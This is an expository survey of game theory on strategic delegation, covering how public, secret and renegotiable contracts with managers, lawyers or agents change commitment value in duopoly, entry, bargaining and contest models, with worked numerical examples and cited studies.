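# When commitments made through delegates cannot be seen: secret, renegotiable and noisily observed contracts

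## Commitment through a delegate, and the assumption that it is seen (1934 to 1987)

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone else in order to change what an opponent does. A company's owner can hire a manager who cares more about sales than the owner does. A government can send a negotiator whose instructions nobody can alter before the deadline, and a trader can leave the bidding to a program. The delegate will then do things that whoever appointed it would not, and an opponent who knows this has to plan around it. The idea grew out of the economics of markets with few firms in the 1930s and the study of bargaining in the 1950s. Economists formalized it in the 1980s.

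That theory assumed that opponents see the delegate's contract, read it correctly and can rely on it not changing. Many real contracts are private, and the parties can usually renegotiate them. Since about 1991, economists and later computer scientists have studied how much of the gain survives when part of this assumption fails.

In this report, the *principal* is the party with a stake in the game, and the *delegate* is the person or program that plays it on the principal's behalf. A *delegation contract* is whatever determines how the delegate plays, whether pay, instructions or code. The *original game* is the game the principals would play without delegates.

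### Why tying one's own hands can pay

The basic insight goes back at least to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied two firms selling the same good, one of which fixes its output first. Suppose that the margin (price minus unit cost) equals 12 minus the two firms' total output, so that every extra unit either firm sells lowers the margin for both. A firm whose rival produces q earns the most by producing (12 − q)/2. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4, because that is the only output that is the best response to itself. The margin is then 4, and each firm earns 16. Economists call this the Cournot outcome.

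Now suppose one firm, the *leader*, fixes its output first, and the other, the *follower*, sees that output before choosing its own. If the leader produces q, the follower produces (12 − q)/2, and the margin is also (12 − q)/2. The leader's profit is therefore q(12 − q)/2, which is largest at q = 6. The follower cuts back to 3, the margin falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

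If the leader could choose again after the follower had settled on 3 units, it would make 4.5 units instead of 6 and earn 20.25. Making 6 is worthwhile only because it pushes the follower down to 3, which requires the follower to believe that the leader cannot change its output. The *Stackelberg outcome* is the result when the follower sees the commitment perfectly and responds to it. The *simultaneous-move outcome* is the result when neither side sees the other's choice. The *commitment value* is the leader's equilibrium payoff in the Stackelberg outcome minus its payoff in the simultaneous-move outcome, here 18 − 16 = 2.

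The economist Thomas Schelling extended the idea from markets to bargaining in general. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that it came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it at work. The best-known example in the resulting article, Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, is a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the true figure, so she won't believe him if he simply refuses to go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $16,500 would now cost him $21,500, more than the house is worth to him. He would now really refuse to pay it, so a seller who would rather sell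 at $16,000 than not at all has to take the offer.

All of this depends on the seller knowing about the bet. Schelling wrote that a commitment must be "unambiguously visible" to the other side, and that without this the device is "a needless surrender of flexibility". He also considered two people who bargain by letter, where a final offer binds its author on signing but reaches the other person days later. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale. A party known to be unreachable by letter has an advantage here, because nothing the other side signs can deter that party from signing first.

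In the same article, Schelling described using a delegate as one practical way to commit, and he identified two mechanisms. First, instructions can limit what the agent may do. A buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months has no power to pay more, and wins if the seller can verify this. Second, the agent can have incentives that differ from the principal's, as in Schelling's example of car insurance. A private driver's threat to sue over a small claim is not very believable, but an insurance company has reason to carry out the threat because it has a reputation to keep up for the next accident.

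### The terms of game theory

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argued that these examples did much to shape game theory after 1960. Schelling's problems could not be stated without timing and information, which theorists of the 1950s mostly left out of their models. The rest of the subject uses the tools that later theorists built.

A *strategy* is a player's plan for every situation the player might face. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the others' strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

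A player with a *pure strategy* leaves nothing to chance, while one with a *mixed strategy* picks an action at random with set probabilities. Myerson gives a game in which two people meet and each is either friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50, and if both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is friendly, that person gets 0 and the aggressor gets 40. It is an equilibrium for both to be friendly, and another for both to be aggressive. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each is friendly with probability 2/3. Friendliness and aggression then have the same expected payoff (33⅓), so each person is willing to choose at random. In general, each player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium make the other player indifferent between the actions that player might take.

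*Subgame perfection* is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium for games in which players move in turn. It rules out empty threats by requiring strategies to remain best responses from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) opens its analysis with an example. Firm A is considering entering a market that firm B has to itself. Entry is profitable for A only if B does not fight, and once A has entered, B earns more by accommodating it. "A stays out, and B would fight if A came in" is a Nash equilibrium, since B never has to carry out the threat, but it is not subgame perfect, because B would accommodate if A entered.

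*Belief updating* is the revision of probabilities using Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Suppose a follower thinks a large and a small output are equally likely, then hears "large" from a source that is right nine times in ten whichever output the leader chose. The follower should now assign a probability of 90% to large. A follower who was already certain would not change its belief, which matters a great deal when observation is noisy.

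### Owners, managers and a bonus for output

Vickers argued that in the entry game B's owners can make the threat to fight credible by hiring a manager who would rather fight than share the market. A can see that this manager would fight, so it stays out, and B keeps its monopoly profit without a fight. A firm can therefore earn more profit when its manager does not aim to maximise profit.

B could get the same result without giving up control. Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, distinguish delegation, where an agent plays the game, from side contracts, where the original player still plays but owes an outsider money depending on what happens. An incumbent that must pay a third party whatever it would gain by accommodating has no reason to accommodate. Schelling's bet on the house price is a side contract and his agent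 with fixed instructions is a delegate, but the strategic logic is the same for both.

Vickers also applied the idea to firms choosing quantities. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, describe his version, in which the manager maximises the firm's profit plus a fixed bonus for each unit sold. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, used a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue instead. This has much the same effect, because a manager rewarded for revenue acts as though the unit cost were lower than it is. In both models the owners set their managers' incentives at the same time, everyone sees those incentives, and then the managers choose outputs.

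Suppose one of the two owners above publicly promises its manager a bonus of 3 per unit. The manager now behaves as if the margin were 3 higher and answers a rival output of q with (15 − q)/2, where an ordinary manager would choose (12 − q)/2. The rival firm, still run for profit, knows this. The two best responses meet at outputs of 6 and 3, and the owner who paid the bonus earns 18. This is the Stackelberg outcome, but the commitment came from the contract, since neither firm moved first in the market.

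The owner keeps the gain even though the bonus comes to 18 (3 per unit on 6 units), because the owner also sets the fixed part of the manager's pay. The manager has to earn in total only what another job would offer, so the owner can take the expected bonus off the salary. The bonus therefore changes the manager's behaviour at the margin without changing the total wage bill.

The rival's owner can do the same. If the two bonuses are b₁ and b₂, the first firm produces (12 + 2b₁ − b₂)/3 and the margin is (12 − b₁ − b₂)/3. The first owner maximises the product of the two by setting b₁ = (12 − b₂)/4, which is 3 if the rival pays no bonus. When both owners choose their best bonus given the other's, each pays 2.4.

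| | Outputs | Margin | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegates | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One owner pays a public bonus of 3 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both owners pay a public bonus of 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

So both owners end up worse off than if neither paid a bonus. Customers gain, because total output rises from 8 to 9.6 and the price falls. An owner who drops the bonus alone does even worse, earning only 10.24 while the rival keeps paying 2.4. The choice between paying 2.4 and paying nothing is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected.

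The direction of the effect depends on whether firms compete in quantities or prices. Fershtman and Judd showed that when firms sell somewhat different products and set prices, owners want their managers to be less eager to sell, because a rival that sees a firm intends to charge more will charge more too. When firms set quantities instead, a rival that sees a firm intends to produce more will produce less. As an example of price competition, suppose each firm sells 12 units, minus twice its own margin, plus its rival's margin. Without delegates, each sets a margin of 4 and earns 32. If both owners publicly penalise their managers for sales, and each picks the best penalty given the other's, margins rise to about 4.36 and profits to about 33.3, at customers' expense. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation brings firms closer to perfect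 competition when they compete in quantities and closer to collusion when they compete in prices.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the contracts, any outcome that cannot be improved for one principal without hurting another can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of a suitable delegation game. Mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is such an outcome, so principals who would defect if they played themselves can sustain cooperation through delegates, even in a single game.

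### How much rests on the contract being public

The basic idea is more robust than the exact numbers in the duopoly. Fershtman and Judd pointed out that if demand were certain and owners could order their managers to produce exactly 4, the Cournot outcome would again be an equilibrium. A manager under a fixed order does not react to anything, so the rival gains nothing by trying to influence that manager. They answered that owners seldom know demand and costs when they write the contract, and want a manager who can adapt. That seems fair, but it makes the bonus of 2.4 a result about one family of contracts. They also showed that the distortion fades as the number of firms grows.

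The timing of output choices also matters. In the model of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, the owners announce the bonuses together, and the managers then choose outputs in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. With two firms and the same demand as above, the owner of the firm that moves first pays no bonus and the owner of the second pays 4. Outputs are 4 and 6, and profits are 8 and 12. The second firm has the leader's output even though it chooses last, because its public contract has fixed how it will respond to the first firm's output, and the first manager has to produce less as a result.

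All of these results require the rival's manager to know the contract, an assumption Fershtman and Judd called a "critical information specification". They gave reasons for accepting it. Firms change their managers' contracts infrequently, so rivals who meet repeatedly in the market would presumably learn one another's incentives. Each owner also wants the rival to know its manager's incentives.

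The first reason depends on repeated play, which their model leaves out. The second explains why an owner would announce a contract, but not how the rival could check the announcement. Later authors have pointed to disclosure requirements. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos quote the observation that regulators in many countries require listed companies to publish what they pay their managers. They also record the economist Michael Katz's reply that these announcements cover the sums paid and not the rules that determined them. The rival would have to respond to the rule, and Katz had shown in 1991 that a bonus it cannot see does not affect its behaviour at all.

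### A two-by-two version

The duopoly has a continuum of outputs, which makes calculations about chance and error awkward. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, use a version with two actions on each side. The leader chooses C (for Cournot) or L (for leader), and the follower chooses C or F (for follower). Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

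| | Follower plays C | Follower plays F |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader plays L** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

Suppose first that neither side sees the other's choice. The leader does better with C than with L whatever the follower does, since 6 is more than 4 and 10 is more than 7. The follower therefore expects C and also chooses C, which gives it 6 rather than 4. The simultaneous-move outcome is (C, C), and both players get 6.

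If the follower sees the leader's choice, it answers C with C, and L with F, which gives it 2 rather than 1. The leader therefore gets 6 from C and 7 from L, and chooses L. The Stackelberg outcome is (L, F), with 7 for the leader and 2 for the follower, and the commitment value is 7 − 6 = 1.

A follower who is unsure what the leader has done must act on its beliefs. If it assigns probability μ to L, playing C yields 6 − 5μ on average and F yields 4 − 2μ, so F is better when μ is above 2/3.

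The payoffs are stylised, but they follow the same pattern as the duopoly. If one firm chooses between outputs of 4 and 6 and the other between 4 and 3, the profits rank in the same order. The first firm does better by producing 4 whatever its rival does, yet it earns 18 instead of 16 if it can show the rival that it is producing 6. In terms of delegation, C stands for leaving the firm to an ordinary profit-maximising manager and L for hiring the manager with the bonus. F stands for the rival, as follower, cutting its output because it has seen which manager was hired.

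## Secret contracts and the return of the original equilibrium (1991 to 2022)

The rival in the duopoly cuts its output because it can see the other manager's bonus, but outsiders often cannot see such terms. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) studied delegation under a *secret contract*, one that opponents cannot observe before they act. Katz showed that, under two conditions, the game with delegates has exactly the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the original game.

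For one condition, Katz assumed that some contract solves two ordinary problems of employing a delegate: the employer may be unable to see how hard the delegate works, and a delegate who dislikes risk will want extra pay for bearing it. Katz also assumed that the existence of such a contract is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The other condition is that the principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort.

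Kopel and Marini (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of managerial contracts in NGOs*, put this in more practical terms. Both parties care only about their average income, dislike effort equally, and have the same information when they sign. The principal can also make the delegate the *residual claimant*, who pays a fixed fee, keeps the remaining profit, and so wants what the principal would want in the same position.

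### Why the outcomes coincide

In any equilibrium of the game with secret contracts, the second principal's delegate plays some strategy s₂. That delegate has not seen the first principal's contract, so s₂ stays the same whatever the contract contains. The first principal can therefore get at most the payoff from a best response to s₂.

The principal can always get its best-response payoff against s₂. A delegate who is the residual claimant will choose a best response to s₂ out of self-interest, and the fixed fee passes the gain back to the principal. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use an even simpler contract in their proof. The delegate gets its normal wage if the game ends as it would under a best response, and nothing otherwise. A principal whose delegate was doing anything worse would switch to such a contract, and nobody outside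 would notice. In equilibrium, then, the first delegate plays a best response to s₂, judged by its principal's payoffs. The second delegate likewise plays a best response to the first, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, any Nash equilibrium of the original game can be sustained through delegates. If each principal sells its place to a delegate for a fixed fee, each delegate has its principal's payoffs minus a constant, so it has no reason to depart from the equilibrium. Neither principal can gain from a different contract, because the other side's play would not change and its own delegate is already playing a best response to it.

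### The duopoly with a secret bonus

Suppose the rival makes 3 units because it believes that the first owner pays the manager a bonus of 3 per unit. If the owner pays the bonus, the owner earns 18, as before. If the owner secretly leaves it out, the rival still makes 3 units, the manager makes 4.5 and the owner earns 20.25. The owner therefore leaves it out, and the rival, who can work this out, will not cut back to 3.

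No other secret bonus does any better. Against a rival output of q₂, a manager with a bonus of b produces (12 + b − q₂)/2, which leaves a margin of (12 − b − q₂)/2. The owner's profit is the product of the two:

[(12 − q₂)² − b²]/4

A secret bonus therefore lowers the owner's profit by b²/4 whatever the rival produces, so the best bonus is zero. Both managers then maximise profit, each firm's output returns to 4, and each owner earns 16.

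The arrangement in which both owners pay a bonus of 2.4 breaks down in the same way. An owner who drops the bonus publicly loses money, because the rival's manager sees the change and expands output from 4.8 units to 5.6. If the owner drops it secretly, the rival's output stays at 4.8 and the owner's profit rises from 11.52 to 12.96.

Secrecy therefore benefits both owners here, who earn 16 each instead of 11.52, but it hurts their customers, who lose the extra output and the lower price. If only one owner can delegate, that owner prefers a public contract, which is worth 2. When firms set prices, secrecy removes the extra profit that both owners made by publicly penalising sales.

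Secrecy does more damage in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two principals get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Fershtman and colleagues showed that public contracts can sustain cooperation in games like this. For example, each principal can promise its delegate a bonus whenever the principal gets at least 3. A delegate facing a cooperator earns the bonus whether it cooperates or defects, so it is willing to cooperate. If it faces a defector, it cannot earn the bonus, so it is willing to defect. A principal who openly hires a defector therefore ends up with 1 instead of 3. If the contracts are secret, the other delegate cannot tell that it is facing a defector, so it cooperates and the principal who hired the defector gets 5. Both principals have this incentive, and mutual defection is again the only equilibrium.

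### Contract terms that serve another purpose

Katz did not think the two conditions usually hold. When they fail, terms that a principal includes only to share risk or encourage effort can also commit the delegate, even though opponents never see those terms.

The duopoly shows how this could work. Suppose the manager also has to look after the firm's existing customers. The owner cannot monitor this work, and the manager will do it only for a bonus of at least 3 per unit. By the formula above, a secret bonus of 3 costs the owner 3²/4 = 2.25 in profit from the market. If the work is worth more than that to the owner, the owner will pay the bonus whatever the rival does. A rival that knows this can predict the bonus without seeing the contract, so it cuts its output to 3 units and the first firm produces the leader's output.

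Once the bonus is large enough to get the work done, the owner gains no further strategic advantage by raising it because, by Katz's argument, the rival would not see the increase. The bonus's side effect can also hurt the owner. In a market where firms set prices, the same bonus would lead the rival to expect a lower price and to cut its own.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Katz's theorem is about Nash equilibria, including those that are not subgame perfect because they depend on empty threats. A secret contract makes some of these equilibria reasonable again.

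The entry game from the previous section is an example. In the version Gerratana and Koçkesen use, firm A gets 0 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and firm B accommodates it, and −1 if it enters and B fights. Suppose B earns 10 if A stays out, 4 if it accommodates A and 1 if it fights. If B decides for itself, it would accommodate, so A enters.

Suppose B signs a side contract that requires it to pay a third party 3 if it accommodates. B is then willing to fight, and with a slightly larger penalty it would prefer to. If A can read the contract, A stays out.

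Suppose instead that the contract is secret, but A expects B to have signed it. A stays out and B earns 10. B gains nothing by secretly signing a milder contract, because A is staying out anyway and B never has to fight or pay the penalty. In the duopoly, by contrast, the bonus made the manager overproduce every day, so the owner could save 2.25 by dropping it.

But A might equally expect B to have signed nothing. Then A enters, and B is better off without the contract, since it earns 4 instead of 1. Both outcomes are equilibria. A public contract would let B guarantee its monopoly, but if the contract is secret, the monopoly depends on what A believes.

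Even that is fragile if the contract costs anything. Suppose B has to pay a lawyer to draw it up, and A cannot see whether B has done so. If A is going to stay out regardless, B will save the fee. A can foresee this and therefore enters.

### Seeing the delegate but not the contract

The last problem goes away if A can at least see that B has hired someone. This is often realistic, because people usually know whether they are dealing with the owner or an agent, even when they know nothing about the agent's pay. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes cases in which secret delegation helps principals who could have played the game themselves. The benefit depends on how likely the opponent is to observe the delegation, whether the game might repeat, and whether the delegate is given incentives (pay tied to results, with the delegate choosing what to do) or instructions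 (a fixed strategy it must follow).

Koçkesen and Ok looked for a general result. In their model, one of two principals may hire a delegate at a small cost, and the other player sees whether it has hired one but doesn't see the contract. They assume that nobody can renegotiate the contract once play begins. Their main example is a bargaining game in which a proposer makes a low or a high offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets $5 and the responder $1. If the responder accepts the high offer, the proposer gets $1 and the responder $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder without a delegate would take $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

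The responder can hire a delegate on one of two contracts. The "tough" contract pays the delegate for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. The "weak" contract pays the delegate for accepting either offer. Against a delegate, the proposer always gets $1 from a high offer, but gets $5 from a low offer only if the contract is weak. The high offer is therefore better if the proposer thinks the chance of a weak contract is below one in five.

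In some equilibria, the responder hires a tough delegate and gets the high offer. In others, it hires nobody, because the proposer would assume that any delegate was weak and offer $1 anyway. Koçkesen and Ok argue that this assumption makes little sense, because a responder with a weak delegate gets the same $1 it could have had by playing in person, and has to pay the delegate out of it. A proposer who unexpectedly meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the responder hired it to be tough. Game theorists call this *forward induction*, which means treating a costly earlier choice as evidence about a hidden one.

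To make this precise, Koçkesen and Ok define a *well-supported* equilibrium. When a player meets something unexpected, its beliefs and response must fit some other equilibrium in which that thing does happen, if one exists. They then prove that hiring depends on whether the original game has a Nash equilibrium in which the principal does better than in the subgame-perfect equilibrium and the opponent responds sensibly at every point. If it has one and hiring is cheap enough, the principal always hires a delegate in a well-supported equilibrium. If it has none, the principal never hires.

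A secret contract is therefore more useful to the firm that moves second in a market than to the firm that moves first. In the Stackelberg outcome of the duopoly, the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. The leader already earns the most it can against a follower that responds sensibly, so it will not delegate. The follower could hire a manager under contract to flood the market, driving the margin to zero, unless the leader makes exactly 3 units. A leader who expects this makes 3 units and the follower's manager makes 4.5, so the leader earns 13.5 and the follower 20.25. Other threats would support other divisions of profit, and the theorem establishes only that the follower delegates and gains, not which division results.

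Whether a player can see that the other has hired a delegate can matter even when they move at the same time, if the original game has several Nash equilibria. Koçkesen and Ok give a coordination game with one equilibrium that pays the first player 3 and the second 1, and another that pays them 1 and 3. If only the first player can hire a delegate, and hiring costs little, every well-supported equilibrium leads to the outcome that pays the first player 3. This is consistent with Katz's theorem because that outcome was already an equilibrium of the original game.

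This argument assumes a lot about how the opponent reasons. In the bargaining game, the weak contract does at least as well as the tough one against either offer, and better against a low one. If the proposer rules out contracts that are dominated in this way, it will expect a weak delegate, and the case for delegation fails. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge this, but reply that even a tiny chance of the proposer seeing the contract is enough to reverse the conclusion, because a tough contract is advantageous whenever the proposer reads it.

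The first experimental evidence was not encouraging either. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) found that responders who used a delegate under an unobserved contract ended up with less, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok object that the experiment defined contracts differently and did not let the delegating player choose to play in person. Without that choice, proposers cannot infer anything from the use of a delegate.

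### Secret contracts on both sides

Koçkesen's *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) lets both players sign secret contracts in games where they move in turn. Any Nash equilibrium outcome can also be an equilibrium outcome with secret contracts if it gives both players more than their individually rational payoffs, meaning what each can secure however the other behaves.

Some of these outcomes are better for both players than the subgame-perfect one. Suppose a lender and a borrower each gain 2 from a loan that is repaid. If the borrower defaults, it gains 4 and the lender loses 2. If the lender then sues, the borrower ends up losing 1 and the lender losing 3. The lender would therefore not sue, so the borrower would default, and the lender makes no loan. But if the borrower expects the lender to have hired an agency that must sue every defaulter, it repays, and both gain 2. The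 agency never has to sue, so the lender has no reason to weaken the contract in secret.

Secret contracts cannot help in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Its players move at the same time and mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, so there is no better equilibrium for a secret contract to support.

### Lawyers and other hired contestants

In litigation, lobbying and patent races, people hire specialists to compete for a prize, and the other side may never learn what the specialist stands to earn. In *Contests with Bilateral Delegation*, Baik and Kim (2014) model this as a contest between two clients, each with a lawyer. Each client promises the lawyer a share of the prize's value for winning and nothing for losing. The lawyers then choose how much effort to spend, at their own expense, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

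Katz's first condition fails here because the clients cannot write contracts about effort, which no court could verify, and cannot sell the case to the lawyer for an upfront fee. So secrecy does not bring back the original game. If both clients value the prize at 100 and fight in person, each spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. If they hire lawyers on secret contracts, each client promises a third of the prize, each lawyer spends only about 8.3, and each client expects 33.3. A lawyer who stands to win 33 fights less hard than a client who stands to win 100, and the other side can predict this because no client would want to promise much more.

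It matters that the clients have to use lawyers. A client who could secretly compete in person against a lawyer spending 8.3 would spend about 20.5, win 71% of the time and have an expected payoff of about 50.6. Baik and Kim assume that both sides delegate, which fits lobbying less well than it fits a court where only lawyers may plead.

When the two clients value the prize equally, public and secret contracts lead to the same result. When the clients value it differently, Baik and Kim find that secrecy brings the two lawyers' rewards closer together. Their equations give the following figures when one client values the prize at 200 and the other at 100.

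| | Public contracts | Secret contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the high-value client's lawyer | 56.9 | 54.2 |
| Reward for the low-value client's lawyer | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Total effort | 22.6 | 23.1 |
| High-value client's expected payoff | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Low-value client's expected payoff | 24.8 | 25.5 |

Public contracts help the client with more at stake, who can promise their delegate a large reward and discourage the other side. The client with less at stake prefers secrecy, unless the other client values the prize more than about 9.5 times as much. Since total effort is higher under secrecy, Baik and Kim suggest that making the contracts public would reduce waste when the effort has no social value, as in much lobbying. The reduction in this example is only about 2%.

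### When the law makes contracts public

Disclosure laws offer a rough test of the theory. If secrecy removes the strategic value of a bonus for sales, firms should start using such bonuses when rivals can see them. In 2006, a rule change in the United States required listed companies to publish more detail about their executives' pay plans. Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, found that companies with large market shares in Cournot-type industries then added revenue-based pay for their chief executives. Competition in the product market became more aggressive at the same time, with more spending on production and lower margins. The duopoly model with public bonuses predicts both changes, and the change in pay is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals already knew each other's contracts.

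Disclosure can also make competition gentler. Kopel and Marini study charities, which in the United States did not have to report incentive pay separately until 2008. In their model, each of two charities tries to maximize its project output, which is the money it raises multiplied by the time its manager spends on the project. Each manager divides their time between fundraising and the project. When one charity raises more, it takes donations from the other, whose manager then spends more time fundraising too.

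With secret contracts, Katz's conditions hold in this model, and each charity rewards its manager for output alone. With public contracts, each charity also penalises its manager for raising money, because a rival that sees the penalty will cut its own fundraising. In Kopel and Marini's numerical example, making the contracts public cuts fundraising from 70% of each manager's time to 61% and raises output by about 20%. This assumes that the charities publish how pay depends on results as well as the sums paid. Katz saw that company disclosures left out how pay depends on results.

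Disclosure has a drawback when charities can choose their projects. Under secret contracts, fierce competition for donors gives each charity a reason to choose a different project from the other's, and disclosure weakens that reason. If projects are as similar as in the example, Kopel and Marini's formulas imply that under secret contracts both charities choose the more popular cause when donors' basic willingness to give to the other cause is less than 60% as high. Disclosure raises this threshold to 66%, so between 60% and 66% it leaves the less popular cause without a charity. Kopel and Marini also find that disclosure can reduce output when one charity's campaigns bring in donations for the other, because there is then too little fundraising to begin with.

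## Contracts that can be rewritten or broken (1988 to 2026)

Making a contract public does little good if the parties can replace it afterwards. Suppose one owner in the duopoly publishes a contract with a bonus of 3 per unit, and the rival responds by settling on 3 units. The owner and manager can now raise the firm's profit from 18 to 20.25 by cancelling the bonus and making 4.5 units instead of 6. Both will agree to cancel because they can share the extra 2.25, for example by adding 1 to the manager's total pay. *Renegotiation* means that principal and delegate replace the contract by mutual consent after opponents have seen or inferred the first version.

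A rival who foresees this will treat the published bonus like one it cannot see, and by Katz's theorem each firm makes 4 units again. The result is the same if the owner and manager secretly cancel the bonus before the rival chooses its output. The commitment holds only if the rival would see any new contract in time to react, because cancelling the bonus would then leave the owner with 16 instead of 18. A trader's published bidding program has the same weakness if the trader can replace it after others have read it.

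*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* points out that a firm can escape a contract as soon as the other party also gains from ending it, whereas it cannot quickly undo an investment in capacity. Most of the early work on managers' pay and company debt as commitments ignored this difference.

### When renegotiation does more damage than secrecy

In games where players move in turn, renegotiation can weaken a commitment more than secrecy does. In the entry game, firm B could keep firm A out by secretly promising to pay an outsider if B accommodated A's entry, because B never had to carry out its threat to fight.

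Now suppose B and the outsider can renegotiate after A enters. Fighting gives B 1 and the outsider nothing, while accommodating would give B 4 before any payment to the outsider. If the outsider accepts 1.5 instead of the full penalty, B gets 2.5 and both are better off than if B fights. A expects this, so it enters.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, give the general argument. A contract changes the outcome of such a game only by making a player act against its own interest at a point that play never reaches in equilibrium. If play did reach that point, the player and the outsider could both gain by rewriting the contract, so they would rewrite it. If renegotiation is unrestricted, only the subgame-perfect outcomes of the original game remain, whether or not opponents can see the contract.

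A contract therefore works as a commitment only if something impedes renegotiation. Most of the research has examined whether the two parties' lack of information about each other can do this.

### An incumbent that knows more than its workers

Dewatripont's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) studied an incumbent firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out. The competitor sees the contract and decides whether to enter. The incumbent then learns something about its own situation that the workers do not know, and their union can propose a new contract.

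If both sides had the same information, they would always agree to cut output to its most profitable level after entry, so the contract would not deter anyone. With private information, Dewatripont found that output could stay above that level even after renegotiation, because a cut may not be *incentive compatible*, meaning that the terms needed for it would give the informed side a reason to misrepresent its situation. Private information can therefore benefit both parties by stopping them from undoing a commitment aimed at someone else, although it usually makes contracts worse by preventing people from sharing risk efficiently.

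Gerratana and Koçkesen analyse an entry game that shows how this works. The incumbent, B, has either low or high costs, and neither the entrant nor the outsider who signs B's side contract knows which. The payoffs below are illustrative but satisfy the paper's conditions.

| After firm A enters | B fights | B accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| B has low costs | 1 | 4 |
| B has high costs | −2 | 3 |

Both kinds of incumbent would rather accommodate, but the high-cost one gains more from it (5 instead of 3). Suppose B first signs a contract with a penalty of 6 for accommodating, so that it would fight whatever its costs. After entry, B offers the outsider 1.5 to cancel the contract. The outsider would get nothing if B fought, so it accepts without needing to know B's costs. B's threat to fight in all circumstances is therefore not credible.

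With a penalty of 4, a low-cost B would fight, because fighting leaves it with 1 and accommodating leaves it with 0. A high-cost B would accommodate and pay the penalty, because that leaves it with −1 and fighting leaves it with −2. If a low-cost B offers 1.5 to cancel the contract, the outsider has to consider that a high-cost B would make the same offer to avoid paying 4. Only an offer of at least 4 is good for the outsider in either case, and a low-cost B will not pay more than 3. The outsider can therefore reasonably refuse, and the contract survives.

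A loses 1 if B fights and gains 2 if B accommodates, so A stays out if the chance of low costs is above two in three. In that case, a public contract guarantees B its monopoly even though B can renegotiate. If low costs are less likely, A enters and B accommodates. If the contract is secret, A may enter even when low costs are likely, because it may believe that B has not signed one.

A contract can survive renegotiation if it makes an exception for the type of player that would gain most from breaking it. Gerratana and Koçkesen apply this to central banks and government budgets, where the temptation to allow more inflation or a larger deficit is greatest when unemployment is high. A commitment to low inflation is more credible if it allows higher inflation in a severe slump, because the parties would be tempted to rewrite a rule without this exception.

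### Public contracts followed by secret changes

In the entry game, the incumbent responds after seeing its opponent's move. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) instead considers two principals whose delegates act at the same time, as in the duopoly. Each principal publicly announces a contract and can then secretly renegotiate it with its delegate. After the first chance to renegotiate, the delegate privately learns its own characteristics and may then quit.

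Caillaud and colleagues found that the announcement can still affect the opponent, depending on how each delegate's best action changes with the other's and on whether the opponent's action directly helps or harms the principal. They introduce the result by comparing firms that compete in quantities with firms that compete in prices.

An example suggests why the type of competition matters. Suppose an owner expects its rival to make 4 units, and its manager's extra cost per unit is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If the owner could see the cost, it would want 4 units from a low-cost manager and 3 from a high-cost one. But a low-cost manager can claim to have high costs and pocket the difference of 2 per unit. To prevent this, the owner has to pay a low-cost manager a premium of 2 for each unit it asks of a high-cost manager. It therefore asks a high-cost manager for only 2 units instead of 3,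 which cuts the premium from 6 to 4.

Now suppose the public contract has promised the manager an average premium of 3, or a premium of 6 half the time. The manager will not accept a secret replacement worth less, so the owner has to pay that much anyway and no longer saves anything by holding output down. The owner will therefore want 3 units from the high-cost manager, and the rival can predict this without seeing the final contract.

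If the rival's output stayed the same, this promise would cost the owner 0.5 in expected profit. A smaller promise would cost very little, because it would move the owner only slightly from its best choice, and the gain from the rival's cut in output would exceed that cost. When firms set prices, a promise that makes the manager keener to sell leads the rival to lower its price too, which hurts the owner. The owner would rather commit the manager to selling less, but a guaranteed minimum cannot do that.

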